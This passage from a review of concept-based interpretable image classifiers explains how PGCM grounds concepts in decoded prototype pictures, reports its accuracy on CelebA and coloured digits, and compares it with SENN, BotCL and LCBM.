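The picture and the concepts of each prototype form one row of the *concept alignment table*. Here is an invented example for the hair in one photograph:

| Picture of the prototype | Similarity | Share | Blond | Wavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long blond hair | 3 | 84% | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Wavy brown hair | 1 | 11% | 0.10 | 0.9 |
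| Short black hair | 0 | 4% | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The probability of "blond" is the average of its column, weighted by the shares: 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.05, or about 0.81. For "wavy" it is about 0.27. The model therefore passes "blond" on, but not "wavy".

Unlike SENN's top examples, these pictures help to determine the prediction. They also give each concept an explicit meaning. Hair counts as blond, for example, if it resembles one of the prototypes marked "blond". But the resemblance is only relative, because the shares always add up to 1. A green wig would still be assigned some mixture of prototypes, even if none of them looked much like it.

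Training rewards correct concepts and correct final answers. A reconstruction term rewards the selector for choosing prototypes whose pictures match the part pixel by pixel, whereas BotCL's consistency loss compares features that people can't see. The last term favours equal shares across prototypes, which encourages the selector to try many of them instead of settling on a few early in training.

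### Why the model decodes and re-encodes each prototype

A prototype starts as a list of numbers, and its picture might not show everything in that list. Suppose the list is (2, 5) and the image decoder uses only the first number, which makes the hair blond. The concept decoder could still use the second number to predict "wavy". The picture would then show straight blond hair while the table listed "wavy", and the user couldn't see why.

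PGCM prevents this by drawing the prototype and then running the picture through the same encoder it uses for image parts. The selector and the concept decoder use the resulting code instead of the original. In the example, the new code comes only from the picture of straight blond hair, so the hidden 5 can no longer affect anything. "Wavy" can stay in the table only if something in the picture supports it.

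Halfway through training, PGCM also replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a training image and keeps it fixed from then on. ProtoPNet makes a similar replacement, but it shows the user a box around a region whose code may depend on pixels outside the box. PGCM blacks out the rest of the image before encoding the part, so the code can't depend on pixels the user doesn't see.

This guarantees that all the information in the code is present in the picture's pixels, but not that a person can see what the encoder uses. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that encoders can respond to compression artefacts and other faint patterns, which real photographs can also contain. A viewer may therefore misread the prototype even though it contains all the evidence the encoder used.

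### Accuracy and corrections

Colamonaco and colleagues tested PGCM with 120 prototypes on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The final task was to predict whether each person was labelled young, attractive and male.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | | 84.7% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| PGCM | 78.5% | 83.0% |

Using the pictures lowered concept accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and task accuracy by one point, compared with a concept bottleneck model. On an easier task, adding two coloured digits, PGCM and the bottleneck model performed equally well. More prototypes improve accuracy but give users more rows to check.

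Users can also edit the model through the table by changing a prototype's concepts, deleting the prototype, or adding a new picture. In the hair example, a user might notice that the long blond hair is wavy and change its entry for "wavy" from 0.2 to 1. The probability of "wavy" then rises from 0.27 to 0.94 for this photograph, and the correction applies to every later photograph that matches the same prototype. Correcting a concept in an ordinary bottleneck model changes the prediction for only one input.

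To test this, Colamonaco and colleagues changed the concept labels of 30% of the 3s to 1s and 30% of the 4s to 8s in the coloured-digit training and validation data. Some prototypes then showed one digit but were listed as another. Correcting these prototypes raised concept accuracy on clean test data from 92.8% to 97.8%. In a separate comparison, deleting them raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%.

A few changes to a table produced this large improvement, and none of the unlabelled methods offers anything as direct. But the test favoured the method, because there were only 30 prototypes and anyone can see that a picture of a 3 isn't a 1. It would be much harder to decide whether a cut-out nose deserves the label "pointy", or to spot a wrong entry in a table of medical scans.

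A user can also correct one concept and have the model discard every prototype that conflicts with the correction, which may fix other concepts too. This worked better on the digits than ordinary corrections did, but worse on CelebA, where the concepts were not closely enough related.

PGCM needs concept labels for training, although a model that relates images to text could supply them. The paper reports no user study, so its claim that users can verify the concepts rests on the design of the table and on examples the researchers examined themselves. Users can check why the model predicted "wavy hair" but not how that affected the prediction of "young", because the task predictor in the experiments was a small neural network.

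### Choosing between the methods

The accuracy figures in different papers are hard to compare. With a ResNet-18 on bird photographs, SENN scored 58.8% in the paper by Sarkar and colleagues, 64.2% in the one by Wang and colleagues and 44.8% in the one by De Santis and colleagues. These differences are larger than many of the improvements the papers report. The table therefore compares each method with an ordinary network from the same paper, where there is one:

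| Method | Concept labels | Accuracy | What a user can check or correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Optional | Concepts alone score 0.8 to 5.4 points below the method's own classifier | Top examples, and whether the two predictions agree |
| BotCL (Wang and colleagues) | None | 0.9 points higher on birds, but lower with more than 200 classes | Top examples with highlighted regions; can switch a concept off |
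| Sinha, Xiong and Zhang | None | 1.1 points higher on average on Office-Home | Top examples from both domains |
| LCBM (De Santis and colleagues) | None | From 1.9 points higher to 7.4 lower | Top examples; can switch a concept on or off |
| PGCM (Colamonaco and colleagues) | Required | 1.7 points lower on CelebA | The pictures used in the prediction; can edit, add or delete them |

If concept labels are available and people need to correct the model, PGCM has the clearest advantage. Without labels, BotCL's predictions are easier to follow than LCBM's because BotCL shows where each concept appears and uses fixed weights. LCBM is better when a few concepts must cover many classes, provided users can accept not seeing what the embeddings contain.

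Switching off an unlabelled concept is also a cruder correction than editing a named one. If one BotCL concept covered both red heads and red flowers, a user could switch it off but could not keep only the heads. In PGCM, red heads and red flowers could have separate prototypes, and the user could delete the flower prototype.
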